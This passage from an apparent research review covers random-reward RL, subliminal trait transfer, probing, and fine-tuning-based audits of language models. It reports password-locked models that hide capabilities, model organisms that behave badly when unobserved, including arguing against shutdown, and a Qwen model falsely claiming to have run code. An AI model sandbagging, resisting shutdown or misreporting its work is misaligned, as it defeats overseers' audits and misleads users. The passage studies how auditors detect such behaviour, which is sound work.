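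| Model and test | Accuracy before training (%) | After random rewards (%) | After true rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |

Training Qwen with rewards assigned at random raised its MATH-500 score by more than half as much as training it with rewards for correct answers. The model could not have learned any mathematics from random rewards, so researchers have looked for an explanation in what was already in the model before this training.

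If a model has a habit that often leads to right answers, such as working through problems in programming code, training that makes the habit more consistent would improve the model. Shao's group suggested that clipping in GRPO has this effect. Clipping keeps training stable by limiting each update, typically so that no word's probability can rise by more than 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

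Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not cause the gains from random rewards. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of words and word pieces, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That calculation doesn't settle the question, because under random rewards the rest of the signal averages zero and its effects partly cancel over many steps, while a consistent bias adds up. If the steps were independent, a bias 17 times smaller would catch up after about 300 of them. Their experiment is better evidence, because the model often improved with clipping off and sometimes got worse with it on. Clipping is therefore unnecessary for the gains, although random rewards could still strengthen a habit in some other way.

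Some models' pretraining data may have included the test problems. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 21.2% of MATH-500 problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Random rewards might make Qwen better at retrieving answers it has memorised.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As the model trained on deliberately incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. Answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, whose problems had not leaked into the training data, and it rose in Llama and OLMo.

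Yan and colleagues also built an intervention that weakens a few units in one layer whenever a probe classifies a question as leaked. They tried it on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The intervention switched on for 79 of them and made 19 of the answers wrong again. It never switched on for the 130 questions from two newer benchmarks. Memorised answers therefore probably account for some of Qwen's gain. However, the model still answered 109 of the 128 questions correctly, and they had been chosen because the model's answer had changed, so almost any disturbance might have changed some of the answers back.

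Memorisation can't explain the gains on the Operation puzzles, because Qwen's accuracy nearly doubled even though neither model completed a single problem word for word. Leaked data are also not enough to produce a gain, since Chen and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test, did not improve in the same way. They add that a stronger Llama model did improve, but this is weak evidence about memorisation because its base model and the model that generated its training data both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

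Wu and colleagues propose that random rewards help on tasks the model is already good at. They measure how good it is by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Starting accuracy is a poor substitute for pass@k. Qwen started higher on BBH (45.2%) than on Operation (27.2%), but it lost 12.5 points on BBH and gained 26.4 on Operation.

Chen and colleagues also favour model strength and support it with a formula. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards destroy an average of

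n(G − n)/G

of the training signal towards correct answers. They argue that this loss is smaller for stronger models. But in a group of 16, the loss is 3 whether 12 responses are correct or only 4. True rewards would also supply a signal of exactly n(G − n)/G, so random rewards destroy all of it on average, however strong the model is. The formula describes what a model misses by not having true rewards, and cannot explain why it ends up better than it started. The supporting experiments are more persuasive. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve when it trained on difficult competition problems, while two stronger models did.

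### The same responses and rewards for two learners

A stronger model writes better responses than a weaker one, so the responses rewarded by coin toss are better too. It may also learn differently from the same responses. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

The experimenters took two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the model had read another 5 billion tokens in "mid-training", a stage that uses more selective and task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to arithmetic problems. The experimenters assigned random rewards to the responses and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination. Within each set, both checkpoints received the same responses and rewards.

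| Source of the responses | Mean gain of the pretraining checkpoint (points) | Mean gain of the mid-training checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Better responses helped both checkpoints, as Chen and colleagues' account would predict. But the mid-training checkpoint gained several times as much as the pretraining checkpoint from either set of responses, and this difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. In one run, the mid-training checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% when trained on responses written by the pretraining checkpoint. The pretraining checkpoint never finished above 9.5% when trained on those same responses.

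The two learners started at different accuracies, 13.5% and 2.5%. Mao and colleagues also report two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before being trained with rewards for correct answers. After that training, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Equal scores are a much weaker match than the equal outputs of the two-weight networks, but here too, a tester who knew only the scores could not have predicted which checkpoint would learn more.

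The effect of random rewards changes unevenly over training. In ordinary runs, where each model learned from its own responses, the mean change at twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. The paired experiment used the mid-training checkpoint with the largest gain, so the contrast with the pretraining checkpoint is probably larger than usual.

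In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train a later mid-training checkpoint on prompts that asked it to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, with random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the prompts left out the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from prompts that contained none, so training probably changed how it responds to a request for mathematics. This fits the idea of an amplified habit, and the researchers accept that the model may only be learning to produce its existing answers more reliably.

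Random pushes may help on average because accuracy has much more room to rise than to fall. At the checkpoint with the largest gain, four of eight runs went from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. If half the runs rise by 55 points and the others lose at most 13.5, the mean gain is at least 20 points, even if chance alone decides the direction of each run. The gains would then be consistent with the theory that J = 0 produces only drift, since drift can have large effects when a small change in the weights makes a model use a skill much more or much less often.

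On this reading, the three explanations are compatible because random rewards change how reliably a model uses something it already has, which may be a way of working, a memorised answer or a general skill. Memorised answers probably matter for Qwen on MATH-500 but not on new puzzles. None of the three explanations yet predicts which checkpoint will improve.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

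In random-reward training, the rewards contain no information about the skill that improves. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's outputs, even though they seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the lists. The student then preferred the same animal.

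Subliminal learning makes inspecting training data even less reliable than it appeared from the misalignment experiments, because a person reading the lists would see only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation that assumes the teacher and student start from the same weights. It also assumes that the teacher has taken one small gradient step on some task, and that the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs. Under these conditions, the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. With squared error, the core of the argument takes two lines. Let δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let ∇f(x) again be the sensitivity of the output to each weight. On any input x, the two outputs differ by approximately ∇f(x)·δ, so one step of size η changes the student's weights by

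Δ = η · (∇f(x)·δ) · ∇f(x)

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ·δ = η · (∇f(x)·δ)²

which is a square and cannot be negative. Because δ was a step that reduced the teacher's loss, Δ reduces the same loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. The input x can be a list of numbers or pure noise. If the teacher's step made it favour owls, then copying its numbers moves the student towards owls too. The overlap may be tiny, however, and the argument gives no minimum size for the effect.

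Li and colleagues, whose kernel links different outputs of one network, analysed a case where a teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. The student never sees a digit. It copies only some auxiliary outputs, which the teacher's training ignored, on images of random noise, and it still learns to classify digits. If the teacher has taken a single step on one digit, copying changes the student's class scores for that digit by approximately

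−η · η_T · M·Mᵀ · g

Here η and η_T are the student's and teacher's step sizes, g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the class scores, and M measures how strongly the class scores and the auxiliary outputs depend on the same weights. M·Mᵀ takes the place of the square in the simpler argument, so the change cannot work against what the teacher learned. M has one column for each auxiliary output, so a network with few of them transfers little. Realistic training takes many steps, which breaks the symmetry, and only part of the change still has a guaranteed direction.

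Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the connection between a model's preference for owls and the numbers it writes is mostly an accident of its weights, which act like a random network in turning preferences into slightly different numbers. A meaningful connection would be, for example, a model that likes cats writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. A student with the same weights has the same accidental connections, so training it on the numbers also moves it towards the preference.

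To test whether the connections were meaningful or accidental, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the connections were meaningful, noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer was 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The result supports the view that the connections are accidental, though Hadley and Gultepe do not claim that it proves accidental connections are the only cause of the transfer. Noise may also make a model easier to change with any fine-tuning.

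If subliminal learning depended only on such accidents, it should fail between models with different starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that it requires shared starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues' failed attempts at transfer between separately initialised models also suggested this.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer does not require shared starting weights. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data or the data itself. They trained students on number lists from teachers that preferred an animal, and control students on lists from teachers without the preference. They varied the training settings widely and counted the students that gave the animal a higher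 probability than every control did. Only about 2% to 6% of students would have done so by chance.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
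| OLMo: the whole base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: pretraining text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, but it was far stronger when teacher and student came from the same base model. The medians exclude students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to require long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

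These findings are consistent with Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which says that shared starting weights are enough for transfer under certain conditions. Without shared starting weights, the overlap is no longer a square and could be positive or negative. It may still tend to be positive if two models have learned similar representations from similar text. The findings contradict the further claim that transfer is impossible without shared starting weights, including Hadley and Gultepe's version of it.

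Accidental connections could still produce most of the transfer within one base model, while weaker connections that many models learn produce the rest. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence about what these shared connections might be. They recorded how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then generated new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. In Pythia, students with the same base model as the teacher acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference from these lists as from the originals. A different model could plausibly also pick up a simple change in how often certain numbers appear. In OLMo, though, the new lists kept only 5% to 36% of the effect, and in earlier work with larger assistant models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of it.

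The role of starting weights also remains unclear. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia, even when the data order differed, but gave no advantage in OLMo once the pretraining text differed. Neither the theorem nor the random-network account predicts this difference between the families.

Transfer between different models was often strong in a second procedure, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. The signal is less hidden here, because the teacher's probabilities can favour an animal's name even when the text never mentions the animal. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer within the same base model fell sharply, and transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million almost disappeared. The procedure still matters in practice,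 because developers increasingly use it to train models and filtering the text would not stop the transfer.

Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in pretraining. With the next-word procedure, teachers made from a checkpoint at step 2,000 passed their preference to students from later checkpoints. Later teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. With number lists, the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were, accounted for about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer within the Pythia models. A failed transfer doesn't show that the data are harmless, because a different student might learn the trait from them. Like Mao's checkpoints, these students differ in what they learn from the same kind of training, and the difference develops during pretraining.

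### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Each of these designs varies something that fine-tuning experiments on a single model hold fixed, but usually several other things change with it.

| Design | What it isolates | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tuning | The base model's contribution, with the same instruction data | Pretraining text, architecture and size |
| Random instead of true rewards | Improvement without information about correctness | Habits, memorised answers and general skill |
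| Identical responses and rewards for two checkpoints | The learner's contribution, apart from the quality of its responses | Mid-training text, amount of training and starting accuracy |
| Subliminal learning between related models | Starting weights, data order or pretraining text, one at a time | Accidental and learned connections between the trait and the data |

An obvious way to improve the cross-tuning experiment is to pretrain one architecture on different texts and then give each version the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as too expensive. The OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used already include versions with the same architecture and starting weights but different pretraining text. Cross-tuning those versions would show whether the biases come from the pretraining text or the network.

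## Further training used as a test

The gains from random rewards were evidence about the models trained on them. A tester can gather such evidence deliberately by briefly fine-tuning a copy of a model under controlled conditions and observing what it learns easily. But the training may create or destroy the disposition the tester is looking for.

### Recovering hidden capabilities

Researchers first used fine-tuning in this way to look for capabilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice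 questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning could also unlock abilities that they had locked with a different password. Fine-tuning on examples that were often wrong recovered less of the ability, however many examples they used.

One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so in this case the training must have revealed an ability the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that in ordinary models it is not always clear whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden capability or restores a lost one. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability.

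This reasoning is harder to apply to dispositions. Almost any capable language model can write a rude or lazy answer, so a tester has to find out how readily it does so.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts sequences well has learned the structure behind them. They describe that structure as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one state. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting position. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position.

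If a network has learned to think of games in terms of positions, it should also use positions when it learns something new about the game. The inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
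5. Compare the answers to pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Because the labels are random, there is no correct answer for a state that the copy has not seen. The probe therefore measures whether the answers follow the states, using two scores:

R-IB = probability of the same answer, given the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states

Vafa and colleagues rescale R-IB and D-IB so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. A network that gives the same answer to every input scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, while one that answers every input at random scores 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB.

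When the outputs are continuous, exact agreement is too strict. The probe then measures how well a copy's answer at one input predicts its answer at another:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of the average loss between h(m(x)) and m(x′)

Here m is a fine-tuned copy, h is a simple function that predicts one answer from the other, and the average is over all the copies. In the experiments on planets, h leaves the answer unchanged, so I is minus the average squared difference between the two answers. The experimenters also calculate I for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the network generalises as the oracle does, a plot of the network's values against the oracle's follows the 45-degree line.

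### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small tasks in which the correct output was a simple function of the system's state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

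They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. A simple method that received the true state recovered the correct law in all five samples.

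Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This conclusion may be too strong, because symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. Either way, the network did not use Newton's law for the new task.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on Othello games almost always predicted legal moves, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.708 and 0.843. On these measures, learning the game gave the network no bias towards board positions. The trained transformer failed to distinguish two positions more often when they allowed the same legal moves, so it may have learned to group positions by those moves. On a much simpler task, tracking a position among five places on a line, training on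 sequences raised R-IB in all five architectures.

However, the trained transformer was much better than the untrained one at learning real facts about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which player had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between such results and a combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published accuracies of all ten networks gives negative correlations of almost the same size (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so the networks with higher scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score contributes a lot to these correlations, though they stay negative without it. A network that has learned little can probably get a high D-IB simply because its answers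 to different positions are unrelated.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB fell to 0.363, and with 500 it rose to 0.853. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence about what the networks had learned. The orbit result is more convincing because the correct forces are known and the predictions did not match them.

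### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but froze the network and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets with physical conditions outside the pretraining range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, which suggests that the network had partly computed the forces.

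After fine-tuning, the representations in the network's deeper layers were very different from the originals. The units with the largest weight changes tracked speed and distance less well than before, but tracked mass just as well. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, and suggest that the network discarded variables that were no longer needed. This explanation is puzzling, because distance matters more for predicting the force when the star's mass is fixed. It also doesn't apply to the larger force test, which used stars of many masses.

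The same paper illustrates the opposite error. Several networks were trained to simulate a supernova but simulated it poorly, and linear probes on their frozen activations barely recovered the gas's internal energy, with a best correlation of about 0.2. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. Someone who saw only the 0.71 might have credited the original network with knowledge it acquired during fine-tuning.

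The reply to Vafa's group is only partly successful. A correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the orbit network's activations contain information about forces, but probes can be surprisingly accurate even on networks with random weights, and the main comparisons do not include such a network. The probe may also have had an advantage because of its training data. Internò and colleagues trained their fluid probes on the varied pretraining simulations, and if they did the same for orbits, the probe was trained on a wider range of systems than was used for fine-tuning.

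A network can represent a quantity without preferring to use it, as Warstadt and colleagues found with grammar. The probe result and the fine-tuning result may therefore both be right, since the probe tests what the orbit network contains and fine-tuning tests what it learns from new examples. In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. The answers were mostly poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law.

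### Changing the network instead of the test

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics and ask why. One cause seems to be the way Vafa's group encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of learned numbers. These numbers started out random, so neighbouring positions were unrelated until training connected them. After training, a linear function of these numbers predicted a planet's coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. That is too imprecise to calculate distances accurately, which may also be why the probe on frozen activations had a typical error of 24.5% despite its high correlation.

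In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

They then gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small errors now built up when it predicted many steps ahead, so they added noise to the past positions during training to teach it to correct them. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could see:

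| Positions visible | R² for reading forces | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With two positions, it computes forces. Newton's laws explain why, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

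A network given only the current and previous positions has to infer the acceleration, and therefore the force, to predict the next position.

The long-history network predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing between the two by their predictions would pick the one that represents forces less well. *From Kepler to Newton*, an ICML 2026 paper, concludes that the correct law is impossible to learn without such inductive biases. But the long-history network's R² of 0.9 for forces suggests that the networks differ only in degree. The task was also easier than Vafa's, since every orbit had the same central mass and the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues checked their networks with linear probes, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian network would do better when fine-tuned on a new physics task.

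### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor of a language model usually has a narrower question, such as whether the model flatters users in some context that nobody has tried. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to answer it without finding the context. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable weights, usually those of a LoRA adapter. Another model scores the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor then calculates

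R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the weights, p = 100%)

If R is close to 1 at a small p, the model needed little change to adopt the behaviour. To interpret R, the auditor repeats the procedure on models thought not to have the behaviour, or on the same model with other behaviours.

The fraction has to be neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is 100%, almost every model learns the behaviour. The tangent kernel gives a rough explanation. It adds up contributions from all the trained weights, so training a random fraction p of them slows learning to about p times its full speed. Suppose that a model ends up a share 1 − e^(−cp) of the way to the full behaviour, where c is 60 for a model that already has the behaviour hidden and 3 for one that does not. These values are invented for illustration:

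| Fraction trained | Model with the hidden behaviour | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% |

In this simple picture, training all the weights very briefly would separate the models equally well. Kane and colleagues consider the fraction of weights trained to be critical, but whether shorter training could serve instead is still an open question.

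#### Models with a planted behaviour

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five model organisms built from Qwen3-8B. Each behaved badly in one way when its instructions implied that nobody would review its responses, and behaved well otherwise. The bad behaviours were sycophancy about faulty reasoning, failing to mention obvious risks, laziness, arguing against being shut down, and recommending tempting short-term choices. Five control models had similar training but always behaved well.

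Ten prompt-based attempts failed to distinguish the organisms from the controls. In five of them, the experimenters wrote the start of the model's reply, for example "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", and let the model continue. In the other five, the model continued a text about an assistant that had the behaviour. A grader counted an output as a "leak" if it admitted to, described or explained the behaviour. The prompts had already described the behaviour, though, so a model without it could also be counted as leaking if it simply continued the text. These attempts show that asking a model to describe itself is a poor test. An auditor who told the organisms that nobody would review their responses, and then asked ordinary questions, would have seen the behaviour.

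When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights on examples without the trigger, every organism scored higher for its own behaviour than its control did. They also trained each organism on all five sets of examples. At 5%, four of the five learned their own behaviour, but not the others, about as fully as when all the weights were trained. Even the lazy organism struggled to learn laziness at 5%, so an auditor who used only that fraction and had no control model would probably have missed it.

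The next test used seven models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had built for testing audit methods. This time the training examples showed behaviour related to the hidden behaviour, rather than the hidden behaviour itself. For instance, a model with a hidden scepticism about AI laws was trained to dismiss safety checks and urge rapid deployment. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly at 10% to 20%. However, the original model had none of the seven models' earlier extra training, so a model with harmless extra training would have been a better control. Kane and colleagues had also selected these seven from 13 candidates because they showed their hidden behaviour clearly when triggered.

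#### Gemma and Qwen

Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found that Google's Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after repeated failures in a conversation, and that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not.

| Model and behaviour | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, distress | Two other models, trained on the same examples | Gemma reached its full-training level at 15–25%; the others did not |
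| Gemma, distress | Answering in Greek; constant references to birds | At 5%, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both others |
| Qwen, fabricated code execution | Angry outbursts; recommending hard drugs | At 5%, R was 0.64 for fabrication and 0.00 for both others |

The 0.89 for Gemma overstates the effect of training. Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for distress before fine-tuning, and 0 for the other two behaviours. Its final score with all weights trained was only 39, after a peak of 61, so the starting score alone would give an R of about 0.38. Subtracting the starting score from both parts of the ratio gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15), or about 0.83, which is still far above the values for the other behaviours.

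The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, because the model scored 1 or less on all three behaviours before training. It is also consistent with an automated search that found prompts eliciting fabricated execution, but none eliciting angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs after roughly a million attempts at each. Still, the three behaviours may differ in how hard they are for any model to learn. A false claim to have run code can appear in an otherwise helpful answer, whereas developers specifically train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs. Dividing by the score at 100% only partly corrects for this.

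#### What an auditor would still need

Limited-parameter fine-tuning works only for behaviours that the auditor already suspects and can illustrate with examples. The AuditBench results show that the examples need not match the behaviour exactly, but nobody has measured how close they must be. The method also does not identify the context that triggers the behaviour, so the auditor cannot use it to tell how often users will encounter the problem.

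The method's error rates are unknown. Seven successes out of seven would not be very surprising even if it missed a third of such models. False alarms would matter more in a realistic audit, which would cover many candidate behaviours. If an auditor tested for 200 behaviours and the method wrongly flagged 5% of those the model did not have, it would produce about ten false alarms. Kane and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and have not compared the method with others under realistic conditions.

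### Revealing a disposition or creating one

One way to tell whether further training revealed an existing behaviour or taught a new one is to consider how much the training examples could have taught. This works well for password-locked programming ability, because a single solution contains very little of what the model does afterwards. It works less well for distress or flattery, because a few hundred blatant examples are enough to teach either to a model with no previous tendency, just as full training taught Gemma to answer in Greek.

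For behaviours like these, the evidence has to come from comparisons. A comparison with a control model is more reliable the more closely the two models match. The five organisms and their controls came from the same base model, whereas Gemma differs from the models it was compared with in architecture, pretraining and much else. Comparing several behaviours within one model avoids that problem, but any differences may arise because some behaviours are easier to learn than others.

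Doing both at once is better. Let L(model, behaviour) be how far a model learns a behaviour at a given p. The useful quantity is

[L(suspect, suspected) − L(control, suspected)] − [L(suspect, other) − L(control, other)]

The first bracket removes the general difficulty of the suspected behaviour, and the second removes any general tendency of the suspect model to learn faster. The experiment that trained every organism on every behaviour comes close to this design. Applying the design to Qwen would mean training a second model on the same three sets of examples. If that model had no known tendency to fabricate code execution but also learned to do so first, the original result would be better evidence about the behaviour than about Qwen.

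Even a well-controlled result shows only that a model learns a behaviour unusually easily, but an auditor often wants to know whether some input would trigger the behaviour now. Neither implies the other. The lazy organism had a working trigger but did not learn laziness easily at 5%. Nadaf's model showed no misalignment until narrow fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned, which could have happened without a trigger already in the model.

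The clearest evidence that a disposition existed before the test is an input that brings out the behaviour in the original model. When a model learns a behaviour quickly in further training, auditors can search for such an input. Even if they don't find one, the fast learning matters to anyone who plans to train the model further, because they may produce the behaviour by accident.

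## Reading a model's internals before the behaviour appears

An auditor who could recognise a disposition in a model's activations would not need to find its trigger or train the model until the behaviour appeared. Several recent studies report something close to this, but they support three different claims. The first is that a feature is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. The second is that the model uses the feature, meaning that changing it changes what the model does. The third is that the feature predicts learning, meaning that we can measure it before a stage of training and forecast what that training will produce. A feature can be decodable without predicting learning, as in the orbit network, where a probe could read forces from the activations but the network learned a new force task badly.

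### Controls for probes

A probe is trained, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from its own training examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. The experimenter gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 1 and "table" always 0, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent them, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identified parts of speech with 95% accuracy but learned arbitrary labels with 90% accuracy, the 95% would be weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

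A control task changes the labels to test whether the probe is too powerful. Running the probe on an untrained network, with the original labels, tests whether training contributed anything. Researchers need both tests because even a modest linear probe can succeed on random weights, as the probes for the number of dots did.

Accuracy also hides how many examples the probe needed. Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, takes this into account by measuring how well the activations help to compress the labels. Imagine sending someone a list of labels when you both already have the activations. You each train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next one, which costs fewer bits the more probability the probe gave it. The total cost is

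description length = −Σ log₂ p(label n | activations, labels 1 to n − 1)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Without useful activations, each label takes one bit to encode, for a total of 1,000 bits. If a probe performs at chance on the first 50 labels and then assigns each correct label a probability of 0.95, the total is about 120 bits. If it performs at chance on the first 600 before reaching the same level, the total is about 630 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to extract in the first case.

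Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that this ease of learning is what probing should measure. They treat the representation and the probe as a single model and calculate how probable the labels were under that model before it had seen any of them:

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | f) · p(f | R, P) df

Here R is the representation, P is a type of probe, and f ranges over the functions that a probe of that type can compute. This quantity, the Bayesian evidence, is low if the probe is too simple to produce the observed labels or so flexible that it could have produced almost any labels. For each representation, Immer and colleagues use the type of probe with the highest evidence, so the comparison does not depend on an arbitrary choice of probe type. The evidence is a product of successive predictive probabilities, so its negative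 logarithm is also a description length.

Immer and colleagues found that random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones on 28 language tasks. For some tasks about word forms, however, fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, had higher evidence than BERT, even though BERT takes context into account.

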